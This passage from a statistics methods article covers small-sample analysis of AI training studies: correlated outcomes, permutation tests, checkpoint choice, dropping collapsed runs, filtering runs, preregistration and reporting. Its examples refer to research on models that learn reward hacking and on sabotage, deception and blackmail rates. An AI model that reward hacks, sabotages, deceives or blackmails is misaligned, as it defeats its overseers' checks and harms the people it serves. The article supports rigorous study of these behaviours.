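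But all ten components come from the same nine runs, and a run that is more misaligned by chance will probably score worse on most of them. The failed run in the Greek fine-tuning study, for example, did badly on both logic and answer format. If the ten differences between the arms are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, one arm will score better than the other on all ten in about 18% of studies even when there is no real effect.

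Correlation also limits how much an average over several outcomes reduces the noise between runs. If k outcomes have equal spread and every pair has correlation ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent outcomes. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. More evaluations can show how widely an effect spreads across behaviours, but they don't add training runs.

### One declared outcome

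The simplest remedy is to name one outcome in advance and base the conclusion on it, because a single test needs no correction. Moumni and colleagues' main measure was the time cars spent queuing. Averaging it over the six scenarios within each seed would have given one difference per seed. The smallest possible p-value would then have been 0.016, instead of 0.375 after correction for 24 tests.

A researcher can also put the outcomes in order beforehand and test each in turn at the 5% level, stopping at the first one that isn't significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 5%. But if the intervention affects only the second outcome on the list, the researcher will probably never test it.

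### A composite score

A composite combines the outcomes into one number per run. To give them equal weight, the researcher subtracts each outcome's mean over all the runs, divides by its standard deviation over the same runs and averages the results within each run. None of these steps uses the arm labels, so an ordinary permutation test on the composite is valid, and its smallest possible p-value is the same as for a single outcome.

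A composite outcome suits broad changes but can easily miss a narrow one. Suppose an intervention shifts all ten outcomes by one run-to-run standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes, the composite shifts by 1.3 of its own standard deviations, so the change is easier to detect in the composite than in any single outcome. If the intervention shifts just one outcome, by three standard deviations, the composite shifts by only 0.4.

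Jose and Stastny's misalignment score combines ten components, and it gave p = 0.008 with four runs in one group and five in the other. Testing the components separately could not have given an adjusted p-value below 0.079. But eight of the ten are ratings of the same transcripts by a single judge model, so that judge's ratings make up 80% of the score. The researchers chose those eight from 38 partly because they distinguished between models. If they made that choice using the runs being compared, the permutation test is valid only if they repeated the choice in every shuffle.

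### The largest standardised difference

Westfall and Young's method keeps the outcomes separate and corrects for testing all of them at once. It works as follows:

1. For each outcome, divide the difference between the arms by the standard deviation of all the runs.
2. Take the largest of these values, ignoring the sign.
3. Shuffle the arm labels, moving all of a run's outcomes together, and repeat the first two steps for every labelling.
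4. The p-value is the share of labellings whose largest value is at least as large as the real one.

Here is an example with four runs per arm and three outcomes, each a percentage:

| Outcome | Treated runs | Baseline runs | Standardised difference | Largest under any labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 38, 40, 41, 43 | 27, 29, 30, 32 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Deception | 20, 22, 25, 31 | 19, 21, 22, 24 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
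| Blackmail | 9, 10, 12, 15 | 8, 9, 11, 14 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

The real labelling gives 1.78. The only other labelling that matches it is the one that swaps the two groups, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and the difference in sabotage is significant. With Bonferroni's or Holm's correction, the lowest possible p-value would have been 3 × 0.029 = 0.086.

A study doesn't always reach this minimum. If the blackmail scores had fallen into two tight clusters unrelated to the arms, another labelling and its mirror image could have exceeded 1.78, raising the p-value to 4/70, or 0.057.

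The choice of statistic also matters, and *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes a version that uses the smallest p-value instead of the largest difference. With few runs, the original problem returns, because every outcome has some labelling that separates the arms completely and gives the same minimum p-value. With five runs per arm and ten outcomes that rank the runs differently, up to 20 of the 252 labellings tie, so the adjusted p-value can be 0.079, the same as Bonferroni's.

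### Pooling shuffles with compound p-values

Another approach compares each test's result with the shuffled results of all the tests. This gives a much finer scale, but the resulting numbers may no longer be valid p-values individually. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, study what they still guarantee. For m tests, compound p-values satisfy

sum over the true null hypotheses of P(p ≤ t) ≤ m × t, for every threshold t

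An ordinary p-value falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time when its null hypothesis is true. Compound p-values have to meet that limit only on average across the tests, so one test can produce too many false positives if others produce few enough.

Suppose a lab runs 20 separate experiments, each with its own four treated and four baseline runs. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. At a 5% target, the procedure can accept one result on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. An ordinary permutation test on four runs per group can't produce a p-value below 0.029, so the procedure can't accept any result unless at least 12 of the 20 experiments show no overlap between treated and baseline scores. Pooling the shuffled results across experiments lowers the minimum p-value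 to 2/(20 × 70), or 0.0014, so one strong result can be enough.

Barber and Samworth prove that if compound p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most 1.93 times the target, or just under 10% for a 5% target. If they are positively dependent, the bound for m tests is the target multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or 18% for 20 tests. In general, no bound can be much better than this.

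The proof that pooled shuffles give compound p-values assumes that the data from different tests are independent. Twenty experiments that each have their own runs meet that condition, but ten evaluations of the same models don't, and neither do 20 interventions that share a set of baselines. For several outcomes from the same runs, Westfall and Young's method is safer.

### Picking a checkpoint

Choosing which checkpoint to score adds another, usually invisible, set of comparisons. If ten checkpoints of a run differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average be 3.1 points above their mean. Scoring the best checkpoint of each treated run and the last checkpoint of each baseline run would therefore create an average gap of 3.1 points even if the treatment had no effect.

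Selecting a checkpoint may also gain little. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. But in mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 310 validation examples beat keeping the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points on new questions (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint.

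The final checkpoint is therefore a good default. A study that needs to select a checkpoint can follow *PragReST* (2026), which picked the one with the highest accuracy on a set of questions that shared no items with its test benchmarks.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) chose most of their checkpoints by hand in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, taking one just after each model reached its peak rate of reward hacking. Selecting on hacking is safer than selecting on the misalignment score itself, but choosing by hand leaves researchers some discretion. A rule such as "the first checkpoint with a hacking rate above 95%" would remove it. Arms that reach that rate at different times would still have trained for different lengths of time.

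### Dropping and replacing runs

A researcher may want to drop a collapsed run because its scores seem meaningless. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov discarded the end of one run after the model began to output random tokens in a small fraction of its answers. They disclosed this and warned that the underlying problem might have affected earlier checkpoints too.

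Dropping whole runs is riskier, because the intervention may have caused the collapse. Suppose two of five treated runs collapse, and the other three are each less misaligned than all five baselines. Without the collapsed runs, a two-sided Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.036 in favour of the intervention. Ranking the collapsed runs as the two worst results gives p = 0.69.

Keeping the raw scores of collapsed runs could be misleading in the other direction, since a model that outputs random tokens will never blackmail anyone and may look perfectly aligned. The researcher has to decide in advance how to rank a collapsed run, and should report the number of collapses in each arm as a separate outcome.

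The definition of a collapse should come from the training logs. *PolyPythias* flagged its two outlying runs by their accuracy. That is reasonable for describing a set of runs, but it would be circular to exclude runs from an accuracy comparison because of their accuracy. Both runs also had loss spikes, so a rule based on those spikes could identify them without using the test scores.

Replacing a seed causes a similar bias. If a researcher always retrains the worst of three treated runs and keeps the new score, the treated arm's average rises by an expected 0.28 run-to-run standard deviations, or 1.1 points if the standard deviation is 4. Replacing a run is harmless if it failed for a reason unrelated to the training, such as a power cut.

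### Keeping only the runs that learned the behaviour

Studies of emergent misalignment often ask what happens after a model learns a narrow behaviour, such as reward hacking, so leaving out runs that never learned it seems natural. In one experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained four models with two seeds each, and two of the models never learned to hack with either seed. A table of misalignment scores covers only the four runs that did learn, so it shows how misaligned those runs became rather than the average effect of the training.

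The filter becomes a serious problem when the intervention changes which runs pass it. Suppose each arm has ten seeds. Six produce runs that learn to hack with or without the intervention, and the other four produce runs that learn to hack only with it. The first group has a misalignment score of 40 and the second a score of 20, regardless of whether the runs learn to hack.

| True effect of the intervention on every run | Baseline, all runs | Treated, all runs | Baseline, hackers only | Treated, hackers only | Difference among hackers |
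|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Raises the score by 8 | 32 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The filter creates a false improvement of 8 points in the first row and hides a real increase of 8 points in the second. The baseline hackers are all eager, while the treated hackers include the reluctant runs, so the two groups are no longer comparable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains more generally that when a treatment affects a later event, treated and control units with the same value of that event are different kinds of units.

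A permutation test doesn't fix this, because a significant result could come entirely from the change in which runs qualify.

If the intervention never stops a run from learning to hack, the data still bound its effect on runs that would hack with or without it. In the example, 60% of baseline runs and all treated runs hack, so runs that would hack either way make up 60% of the treated arm. The researcher can average the six highest treated scores, then the six lowest, and compare each average with the baseline hackers' average. In the second row of the table, this puts the effect between −5.3 and +8 points. This range includes the true value but doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

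Models trained on Jose and Stastny's documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, so the runs that hacked may include some that would not have done so without the documents. The comparison understates the documents' harm if these additional runs tend to be less misaligned than the others, and overstates it if they tend to be more misaligned. Reporting how many runs in each arm qualified for the comparison, along with the average over all runs, would help readers judge this.

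Filtering runs is much safer before the intervention than after it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained models to misbehave, excluded the runs in which this failed, and only then applied the training they wanted to test, so that training couldn't affect which runs qualified. A model can still pass the filter because it scored high by luck, and its next score will then tend to be lower even if the training does nothing. Scoring the selected models again before the intervention removes this bias.

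Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested an early-warning method on 30 trained models per condition. In one condition, the median warning came 13 steps ahead across all 30 models and 29 steps ahead among the 18 that passed a threshold fixed in advance. They kept the full set as their main result and used the split by threshold only as evidence about why the method works.

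### Rules to fix before training

Most of these problems disappear if the researcher settles a few questions before the first main run:

- Which outcome decides the result, or which outcomes enter the composite or the test of the largest difference?
- Which checkpoint will the study score?
- What in the training logs counts as a failed run, and how will the analysis rank it?
- Which causes justify a replacement, and which seed comes next?
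- Does any filter apply, and does it come before or after the intervention?
- How many runs will each arm have, or what is the stopping rule?

Preregistration means recording these choices in a dated document before seeing the results. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of training models to respond in a user's own variety of a language, froze its plan on 1 October 2026 (Hong Kong time), after an outage delayed the original deadline but before any of the main runs had produced output. The plan set out the hypotheses, the results that would count against them, the main quantities to estimate and the exclusions. The authors released the file with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that would reveal any later edit.

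They also published a log of departures from the plan. The study used 287 requests instead of 300, dropped one labelling step and added an extra training dose. Its bootstrap left out the planned grouping by task type, so they repeated the analysis with it. All ten main contrasts stayed above zero, and the intervals were 0.93 to 1.02 times as wide as before. However, the bootstrap resamples requests, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs, and preregistering the analysis doesn't fix that.

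A plan also makes failures visible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* preregistered its reinforcement learning stage and reported that one improvement, a 9.1-point gain in obeying a request to think in English, fell short of the target. Szandala and Raczkowski reported that one of their six predictions failed, and labelled the second method, under which it held, as post hoc.

Changing which responses are excluded can change a conclusion. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of whether models leave out important medical information, planned to exclude empty answers and average the scores within each scenario. Instead, it gave GPT-5.2's empty answers an omission score of 4 and analysed individual responses. A table lists each planned test beside the test actually run, and shows that under the original plan five of the six models met the criterion but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

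### What to publish

A reader can check a small training study, and combine it with others, if the researcher publishes:

- every run's score on every outcome, including those that showed no effect;
- each run's seed and the random choices it controlled;
- every run that started, with the reason for any exclusion or replacement;
- the stopping rule and the number of times anyone tested the results;
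- the unit behind each error bar, such as runs, test items or sampled answers.

A table of individual run scores usually takes only a few lines, and it can let other researchers combine studies that are inconclusive alone. Suppose two labs each train three runs per arm, and every treated run beats every baseline in both. Each lab has only 20 ways to assign the labels, so neither can report a one-sided p-value below 0.05. With the individual scores, a third researcher can add the two standardised differences and shuffle the labels separately within each lab. This gives 20 × 20 = 400 labellings, so the combined p-value is 1/400 = 0.0025.
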